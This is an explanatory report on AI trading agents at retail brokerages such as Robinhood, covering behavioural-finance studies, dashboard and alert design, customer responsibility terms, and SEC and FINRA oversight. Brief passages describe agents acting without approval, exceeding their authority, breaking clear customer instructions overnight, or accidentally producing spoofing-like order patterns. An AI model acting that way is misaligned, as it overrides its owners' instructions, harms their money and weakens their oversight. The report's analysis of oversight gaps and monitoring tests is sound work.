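The account earns the same amount in every row, but someone who checks it daily sees a loss almost half the time. Most people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. On a $10,000 account, an average winning day brings $82 and an average losing day costs $79. If losses count double, the average day feels like losing $35 (0.513 × $82 − 2 × 0.487 × $79). By the same calculation, the average year feels like gaining about $480.

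Economists call this combination of frequent checking and sensitivity to losses myopic loss aversion. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment that supported two of its predictions: people accept more risk if they evaluate their investments less often, and if all payoffs rise enough to eliminate losses. Participants with the most frequent feedback had the most information, but they took the least risk and earned the least money.

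The evidence on real trading is less complete. *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions* (Iqbal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern when retail traders invested in a laboratory market. The traders' behavior in the laboratory partly predicted their real trades over two years.

A customer who watches the profit figure all day may therefore tell the agent to hold more cash, or disconnect it after an ordinary dip. This is a mistake only if the risk was worth taking. Investors in a broad stock fund can reasonably expect a reward for their patience, but someone whose unproven agent holds three volatile stocks may be better off if the daily losses scare them into quitting.

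Frequent checks also don't discourage some kinds of risk. The owner of the agent that sells options and gains $100 in most weeks would see only gains until the first $3,000 loss, so checking often wouldn't make the owner cautious before then.

### Alerts that prompt a trade

An alert can reach customers when they aren't using the app, while a profit figure affects only those who open it. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) studied a broker that sent customers short messages about individual stocks. The messages contained only public information and no news about the companies' businesses. The broker sent each message to a small share of its customers, so the researchers could compare recipients with people who traded the same stock at the same time without a message.

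Trades within 24 hours of a message had 19 percentage points higher leverage, or about $190 of extra positions for every $1,000 of the customer's own money. Half of these trades came within 81 minutes of the message. Recipients also traded more and took larger positions, and the effect on leverage was stronger for men, younger people and less experienced investors. The broker could have picked recipients who were about to take more risk anyway, but the result held among customers who had never traded the stock before and those who had not looked it up on the broker's website.

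Robinhood's own alerts have had a similar effect on the amount of trading. By default, the app notified customers when a stock they owned rose or fell 5% during the day. *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing* (Moss, 2022) found that retail trading in the stock was about 25% higher in the fifteen minutes after such an alert than in the fifteen minutes before. Sales made up 75% of the increase after a rise, and purchases made up 83% after a fall. Moss estimated that only about 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded it within an hour of an alert.

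*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which 9,140 people were given a simulated trading app and a small amount of real money. Prices moved unpredictably and each trade cost 2%, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and then stop trading. The group with a plain app still made an average of 13.6 trades in five minutes. Frequent pop-up notifications about price moves raised this average by 11% and increased the share of trades in the riskiest investments. But people's final portfolios were no riskier, and the notifications did not significantly affect their trading earnings.

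Rewards can have a stronger effect than alerts. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, tested two app features on 2,430 people who traded with play money. One feature gave points for trading, and the other listed the most traded stocks. OSC (2022) found that the points raised the number of trades by 39%, even though their value was negligible.

These experiments used price alerts or points, whereas Robinhood notifies owners of agents about completed trades. Such a notification may still prompt a decision. An owner who reads "Sold Ford at a $6 loss" can open the chat and tell the agent to buy the stock back, or to stop selling at a loss. Agents are attractive partly because they can follow a plan while their owners do something else. An agent that trades ten times a day sends its owner ten notifications, and each may prompt the owner to interfere with that plan.

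Glaze found in *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect* that Robinhood's notifications strengthened investors' tendency to sell stocks that had risen and keep those that had fallen. An owner with this habit could overrule an agent that was correctly selling a losing stock.

### Lists of winners and the option to copy them

Rankings can change how much risk people take, even when they know exactly how risky each choice is. In *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018), 176 students chose among four simulated investments, from a safe one to one with a 4% chance of crashing in each of up to 40 periods. Anyone who held the riskiest one throughout had an 80% chance of a crash. The students knew these odds and could run as many practice simulations as they liked.

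Each participant chose an investment twice. Before the second choice, one group saw a list of 80 earlier participants, ranked by profit, with the investment each had chosen. Another group saw the same list with a "copy" button beside each name. Participants who copied someone received whatever that person had earned in the second round, without knowing in advance which investment that person had chosen for it.

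| What students saw before the second choice | Share choosing the riskiest investment |
|---|---|
| No list | 32% |
| Ranked list | 48% |
| Ranked list with a copy button | 65% |

The 65% includes students who copied someone with the riskiest investment in the first round. A separate test of attitudes to risk suggested that this investment would suit only 1 of the 48 people in that group. The more cautious students were more likely to copy, perhaps because they wanted someone else to make a difficult decision.

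Of the 17 copiers, 12 chose the top earner. That person happened to switch to a much safer investment in the second round and did well, so students in the copying group earned the most on average. But the copiers had expected the strategy that put the leader at the top of the list, and they got a different one. Someone who copies a top-ranked agent could also end up with a different strategy after its developer changes the model, and the results might be worse.

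The OSC's second trial, reported in *Gamification Revisited*, tested copying with 3,509 people in a simulated stock market. Participants who saw the trades of a "high performing" user put 18% more of their trading volume into the stocks that user promoted. A feed of posts from other users had a smaller effect, 12%. Neither feature raised the total number of trades, so people mostly shifted their trading toward the promoted stocks. Participants had to enter every copied trade by hand, and OSC expects a larger effect on platforms that copy automatically.

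The evidence on leaderboards is more mixed. In the same trial, people who saw their own weekly returns ranked against others' made 14% fewer trades than the control group, although the researchers had predicted they would make more. People ranked in the middle traded more than those at the top or bottom. In the UK experiment, a leaderboard did not significantly change the number of trades, but participants bought 6% more shares.

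A list of top trading agents is closer to the copying experiments, because users choose from the list instead of competing on it. A platform that sorts agents by recent profit and puts a "use this agent" button beside each would probably lead customers to take more risk. Many would also pick the same few agents. In May 2018, the top 5% of copied traders on eToro accounted for about 93% of copying relationships, according to Apesteguia and colleagues. If most customers of a platform choose the same agent, they will all try to sell at once.

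Listing the losers as well may not prevent this. Among students who saw the list without a copy button, more than half looked at the five lowest earners, yet the group still took more risk than students who saw no list. By showing short-term rankings, the platform would encourage extra risk while giving users very weak evidence of skill.

Paying the people behind the top-ranked entries could make matters worse. In 2018, eToro paid popular traders up to 2% a year of the money that other users had invested in copying their trades. A developer paid in a similar way would have a reason to launch several risky agents and promote whichever one got lucky.

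### Why a small adjustment is so appealing

Controls influence people's choices too. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' results on a math test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. The second study varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

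| Permitted adjustment to each prediction | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

People wanted some control over the model's predictions but cared little about how much they had. Those who could adjust the predictions by up to 2 points changed them by only 1.3 points on average. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and thought the model performed better.

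Allowing participants to make small changes to the model's predictions persuaded more of them to use it. This helped them because the model predicted better than they did, and small changes could do little to reduce its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people often make such forecasts worse by adjusting them.

Trading agents have no comparable record of beating their owners, or even an index fund. An adjustable setting could persuade customers to trust a poor agent as easily as a good one. For example, a "caution" slider might only be able to lower the share of a $1,250 account held in stocks from 80% to 78%. If those stocks fell 30%, the slider would reduce the loss from $300 to $292.50. Moving it might make the owner feel much safer, but that sense of control would be mostly false because the slider saves only $7.50.

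A setting that can move the whole account into cash, or a hard limit on the size of a position, gives users real control. The dashboard can show how much control each setting gives by displaying what it would change in dollars. Customer satisfaction is a poor test of control, since people in the experiments were nearly as willing to use the model with 2 points of control as with 10. An approval button may also appeal to users who have stopped reading the requests.

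### The case for watching closely

An owner who checks the dashboard once a year would avoid a lot of needless worry, but might miss an automation that loses more than half the account overnight. Regular checks can catch a duplicate order before the agent repeats the error, or a subscription that costs more than the agent earns. They can also reveal fraud, provided the owner compares the dashboard with a statement sent directly by the broker.

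Alerts can do part of this monitoring. Moss points out that they spare investors from following every stock themselves. Moss also found that alerts had no meaningful effect on how well retail trades as a whole predicted the following week's returns. Glaze notes that in some other studies, paying attention reduced the tendency to sell winning stocks and keep losing ones. The type of attention may matter, since a customer who reviews a month of trades is likely to think harder than one who taps a notification.

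Customers may also build skill by watching the agent, but they learn little from a profit figure, because a $40 loss doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake. Regularly comparing each order with their instructions would be more useful practice.

### What the broker earns from activity

Some brokers earn more when their customers trade more. Under an arrangement called payment for order flow, trading firms pay a broker for sending them its customers' orders. In *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*, Cielak (2026) describes concerns that platforms use notifications, badges and trade prompts to exploit customers' biases for profit, and considers them especially relevant where brokers receive these payments.

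Trading records from real UK apps are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) sorted apps by how many attention-grabbing features they had. The typical user of the apps with the most features made seven times as many trades as the typical user of the apps with the fewest, and users of the feature-heavy apps also earned significantly lower returns. But the feature-heavy apps attracted different customers, and nearly all of the gap in returns came from cryptocurrency and contracts for difference, which only those apps offered.

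With trading agents, a broker could earn more from activity without sending the customer any notifications, because an automation that trades every hour places orders even while its owner is asleep. The default settings would matter more than notifications, especially how often an automation runs and whether each trade needs approval. A broker also has reasons to restrain an agent, since a customer who loses everything stops trading and may complain. Customers can't tell from the dashboard which of these interests shaped the defaults, but the broker could at least show how much it earned from the agent's orders.

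### Digests, exceptions and longer time spans

The evidence favors showing profit less often and reporting the agent's mistakes immediately. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, though not on owners of trading agents.

| Design | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Charts that show long periods by default | Workers who saw long-term returns put more of their retirement savings in stocks | Whether this helps when the agent's strategy is unproven |
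| A weekly digest in place of a live profit figure | Infrequent feedback led to more risk and higher earnings in Thaler and colleagues' experiment | Whether customers would open the app anyway |
| Alerts only for exceptions | Frequent price alerts raised trading in the UK experiment | Whether alerts about the agent's errors lead to better decisions |
| A list of agents without a copy button | 48% of students chose the riskiest investment without the button, compared with 65% with it | Whether sorting by something other than profit reduces the effect |

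The result on retirement savings comes from *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, which compared long-term returns with one-year returns. Agentic accounts are too new for a direct copy of this design, since none at Robinhood is a year old. Filling the gap with decades of stock market history would make the agent look far better tested than it is. A dashboard could instead open on the account's full history and leave the daily view one tap away.

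The hard part of designing alerts is deciding what counts as an exception. Price moves of 5% are common in an account with several volatile stocks. If an agent holds ten stocks, each with a daily volatility of 2.5%, and daily returns follow a normal curve, there would be about 115 such moves a year, or more than two alerts a week. Moss's results suggest that some customers would respond to each alert by trading.

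An alert about the agent's conduct gives the customer something more useful to act on than an alert about profit. It could report an order that broke a written rule, a purchase that duplicated an open order, or a scheduled sale that didn't happen. Routine trades could wait for a weekly digest: "Your agent placed six orders this week. All six followed your rules. Fees and subscriptions cost $4.10." The customer could still look up the profit at any time, but the app would not send alerts about it.

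## Who is responsible for watching

An alert about a broken rule does nothing until somebody reads it, and Robinhood's terms give that job to the customer.

### What customers take on

In its *Agentic Trading overview*, Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places orders, even if they have told it to trade without asking. Customers must review account activity, monitor positions and make sure the agent is "operating as intended". Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions and does not supervise or audit outside agents.

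Reviewing activity and positions mostly takes time. Making sure the agent works as intended is harder, because the customer has to know what it should have done. A customer who asked for little-known AI suppliers has the same duty as one with the precise ROAR rule, but has almost nothing to check the purchases against.

The hours a customer would have to watch are also long. In September, Robinhood advertised its in-app agents as able to trade "around the clock", and its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, promotes the planned Loops feature as "Your team that never sleeps". The regular US stock market is open for 32.5 hours a week, but cryptocurrency trades for all 168, and Robinhood plans to add weekend stock trading early next year. A customer who sleeps eight hours a night is away for at least a third of the week.

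Robinhood also warns that agentic trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so customers may be unable to perform the monitoring duty it gives them. This is less contradictory if the duty is mainly a rule about who bears the losses. The public pages set no schedule for checking and list no penalty for failing to check, so a customer can look once a week as long as they accept whatever the agent loses in between.

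Robinhood wrote these disclosures for outside agents, and the product page for its in-app agents repeats them. The *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the in-app agent describes that agent as Robinhood's own product running on another company's model. It states that Robinhood does not "author or endorse" the agent's responses and that the user directs the strategy. Bringing the agent into the app gave Robinhood far more information about what the agent does, but the test terms still made the tester responsible for the trades.

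Testers also took responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. One form is spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. An agent that keeps replacing its orders as the price moves could produce a similar pattern by accident, and few customers would recognize it in an activity feed. Under the public terms, customers also "assume all risk" for the agent's trades, and LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) suggests this may extend to civil, regulatory and even criminal violations. But a contract between a broker and a customer doesn't bind prosecutors or regulators, who can decide for themselves whom to pursue.

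### Information that nobody is there to see

Under an unusual clause in the employee agreement, testers who turned approvals off or created automations accepted that they might not see the quotes, disclosures and confirmations they would see when placing a trade themselves, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". They agreed to look this information up afterwards in their account, confirmations and statements. They also agreed not to hold Robinhood liable for its absence, as far as the law allows.

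The clause addresses a real problem, since an app can't show a quote to someone who is asleep. But the price is less useful to customers in a statement after the trade, because they can no longer refuse it.

The clause may also have less effect than its wording suggests. The Securities Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with the act, and the agreement preserves testers' existing rights as customers. More importantly, the agreement was a pre-release document for employees. Robinhood's public pages on agentic trading do not include the clause, and in early November its *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agreement for agents. A similar clause could still be in the general customer agreement, which Robinhood updated on September 30, the day after it announced the in-app agents, so it is unclear whether ordinary customers have accepted one.

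Another clause treats a notice as received once Robinhood sends or posts it, even if the tester never opens it. An alert sent at 3 a.m. would count as received immediately, although the tester might not see it until morning.

Robinhood's app also has a separate AI tool, the Cortex assistant. Under an early 2026 version of the *Cortex Agreement*, which Robinhood has since revised, the assistant could prepare an order but not place it without the customer's explicit confirmation. The table compares what customers or testers see in advance under each arrangement.

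| Arrangement | What the user sees before the order | Who is responsible for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex assistant, early 2026 terms | Price, quantity, order type and fees, with a button to confirm | User |
| In-app agent with approvals on, employee terms | The proposed trade, with a request to confirm | User |
| In-app agent with approvals off, employee terms | Possibly nothing | User |
| Outside agent told not to ask, public terms | Possibly nothing | User |

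The information shrinks from row to row, but the user's responsibility stays the same.

### Two readings of the same dashboard

A defender of these terms can point out that self-directed investors have always borne the losses from their own decisions, and that handing the choices to software is one of those decisions. The customer opens the account, chooses how much to put in it, writes the instructions and can disconnect the agent. Under the employee terms, a customer who turns approvals back on and pauses any automations will again get the usual information before each trade. A customer who wants a professional to take more of the responsibility can pay an investment adviser, and Robinhood sells managed portfolios through its own registered adviser.

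Making the brokerage supervise outside agents would also have drawbacks. The brokerage would need access to customers' conversations with other companies, and it would have to second-guess orders that look foolish but are what the customer wanted. If it had to pay for the losses from every bad choice, it would probably stop accepting outside agents.

Critics can reply that the terms assume a customer who notices mistakes in time. In the experiments on oversight, people missed roughly half of an agent's errors even when they had reason to look for them. A customer has even less chance of catching a mistake in an order that executes within seconds. On this reading, the dashboard mostly helps the brokerage in a dispute, because the brokerage can point to the notification and the listed trade as evidence that the customer had the chance to object.

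Which reading is more convincing depends on the cause of the loss. If a customer asks for risky stocks, reviews and approves the orders, and loses money, the first reading seems right. The second is stronger if the agent breaks a clear instruction while trading overnight, because the customer has no real chance to stop the trade.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when companies share a fault. Suppose the brokerage's server is slow to report a purchase of 16 Ford shares, so the agent orders 16 more. Robinhood disclaims losses from "agent-generated decisions", and the agent did decide to place the second order, but it did so because of the delay. The customer caused neither the delay nor the second order. Under the employee agreement, disputes go through the arbitration process in Robinhood's customer agreement. Arbitrators generally don't set binding precedents, so a ruling for one customer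 might not help the next.

### Is the agent giving advice?

The law gives investors more protection when someone advises them. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest when they recommend a trade or strategy to a retail customer. A broker that only carries out the customer's own orders has fewer duties.

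This is why it matters that Robinhood describes the agent as following the customer's strategy. The employee agreement states that nothing the agent produces is a recommendation or investment advice. That is easier to accept for the ROAR rule, where the customer chose the stock, the amount and the trigger, than when the agent picks ten obscure companies and buys them. LexBlog points out that disclaimers don't settle whether a fully autonomous system gives "investment advice" under the Investment Advisers Act, because that depends on the law's definition, not only on what the parties call it.

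An outside trading agent sends orders straight to the customer's account, as older auto-trading services do. In *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes auto-trading as a third party sending trades directly to an investor's account for immediate execution. It warns about unregistered sellers, some of whom promise monthly returns above 10%. The company behind a general-purpose model differs from these services because it sells the same model to people who write emails or code, and the customer supplies the trading instructions. A developer who charges a monthly fee for a ready-made trading agent is much closer to the services FINRA describes.

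The word "agent" can mislead customers. Ruppert notes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that an agent is ordinarily someone authorized to act for another person or organization, whereas AI agents are programs. A human agent owes legal duties to the person they represent. Software can't owe legal duties or pay damages, so a company or the customer has to bear the loss.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

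On June 23, 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to explain who is responsible. The letter, published by Rep. Bill Foster's office (2026), contains 13 questions to the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins. Several bear directly on the dashboard:

- Has the SEC required or recommended funding limits, order-size limits, trade approvals, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes?
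- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties, including supervision and Regulation Best Interest?
- When would an agent's developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Must agents act in the customer's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records?

In the letter, the members also asked whether the SEC had given any company formal approval or guidance before the launch, whether similar agents could destabilize markets by trading alike, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws. They objected in particular to brokers' disclaimers, which they said leave it unclear who is responsible for what. They wanted the SEC to revisit a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors.

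They asked for answers by July 31. On August 13, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public response. In November, Finder still mentioned the deadline but no answer. Neither source rules out a private reply, which agencies often send to members of Congress. The signatories were in the minority party and could not compel a response.

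Atkins had already said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, according to elmerdata.ai. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he also saw no need for entirely new rules for AI, and that firms should expect questions about how they govern and explain their models. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026) cites the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as a good precedent. The SEC let those systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier rules for exchanges.

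The principle that firms are responsible for their tools applies fairly well to Robinhood's in-app agent, since Robinhood built the tools around the model and offers the agent to customers. It is a poor fit for an outside agent because, as elmerdata.ai points out, the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects them, which makes it unclear who "deployed" the combined system.

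Even a clear answer might not help a customer who has lost money. A firm can be responsible to the SEC for testing and supervising its agent and still owe the customer nothing for a trade that went badly. The SEC would have to address compensation separately, or leave it to arbitrators and courts.

### What FINRA tells brokerages about their own agents

FINRA has gone further than the SEC in describing how to oversee an agent, but its advice is for brokerages. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It also warned that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialized work, a concern relevant to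 Robinhood, which lets customers connect general-purpose applications such as ChatGPT.

FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it mentioned logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. A brokerage can assign trained staff to this work, while a Robinhood customer who has to make sure that an agent works as intended does it alone, with notifications and an activity feed.

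FINRA published the next edition of its oversight report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

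FINRA suggests that professional firms keep their agents away from trading systems, while ordinary customers can let an agent trade without asking them first. The difference has some justification, because an agent inside a brokerage's systems might reach thousands of customers' accounts, while a retail agent can trade only in its owner's agentic account. The advice is harder to reconcile with agents that brokerages themselves supply to customers, and it is unclear whether FINRA meant to include those.

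These are suggestions, not new rules, but existing rules still apply. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA say a firm's obligations don't change when it uses AI to produce recommendations. That helps a customer whose broker made a recommendation, but it doesn't settle whether an agent's purchase counts as a recommendation.

According to Finder, Australia's regulator ASIC also named agentic AI as a systemic risk in its 2026 outlook because the technology can plan and act independently. The outlook warns the industry but does not prescribe what customers must see. The EU does so for contracts for difference, requiring firms to display the share of retail accounts that lose money.

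### Rules for the screen

Regulators could avoid part of the argument about advice by setting rules for the interface. For instance, a rule that every agentic account must have a loss limit would apply whether the agent counts as an adviser or a tool. The letter to the SEC lists several features that such rules could require, and Robinhood already offers some of them voluntarily, including trade approvals.

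The usual objection to mandatory disclosures is that people don't read them. India's experience with loss warnings supports this, since the number of derivatives traders fell only after the regulator restricted the products themselves. A mandatory warning about the risks of AI agents would probably do no better. Requiring users to approve every order could fail the same way, because users may tire of the requests and approve them without reading.

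The objection is much weaker against rules that work without the customer's attention. A default cap on daily losses protects someone who has never opened the settings page. Another rule could require dashboards to offer to cancel an agent's open orders when a customer disconnects it. Many customers won't know that disconnecting can leave those orders open until they need to stop an agent quickly. Regulators could also require the activity feed to list each time an agent reads account data. Few customers would check this every day, but they could look at it when they suspected a problem.

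Under such rules, a cap that suits a small account could block ordinary trades in a large one. Regulators could let customers change the defaults, but only after a delay of, say, a day, so that nobody removes a loss limit in the middle of a losing streak.

Regulators could also set a standard for results instead of prescribing a design. They could require any brokerage that relies on customers to catch an agent's mistakes to run the planted-order test that Hsu and colleagues suggest and publish the catch rate. If the rate was too low, the brokerage would have to improve the screen or add limits that don't depend on customers. This would be harder to enforce than a required font size, because firms could plant errors that are easy to spot. The regulator would therefore need to choose the test orders.

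When a customer uses an AI agent from outside the brokerage, rules for brokerages would cover only part of what the customer sees, because the AI company controls the conversation, including the agent's reasons and often its requests for approval. A rule about how agents explain their trades might apply to Robinhood's own chat window but not to ChatGPT's, unless OpenAI has to register with the SEC.
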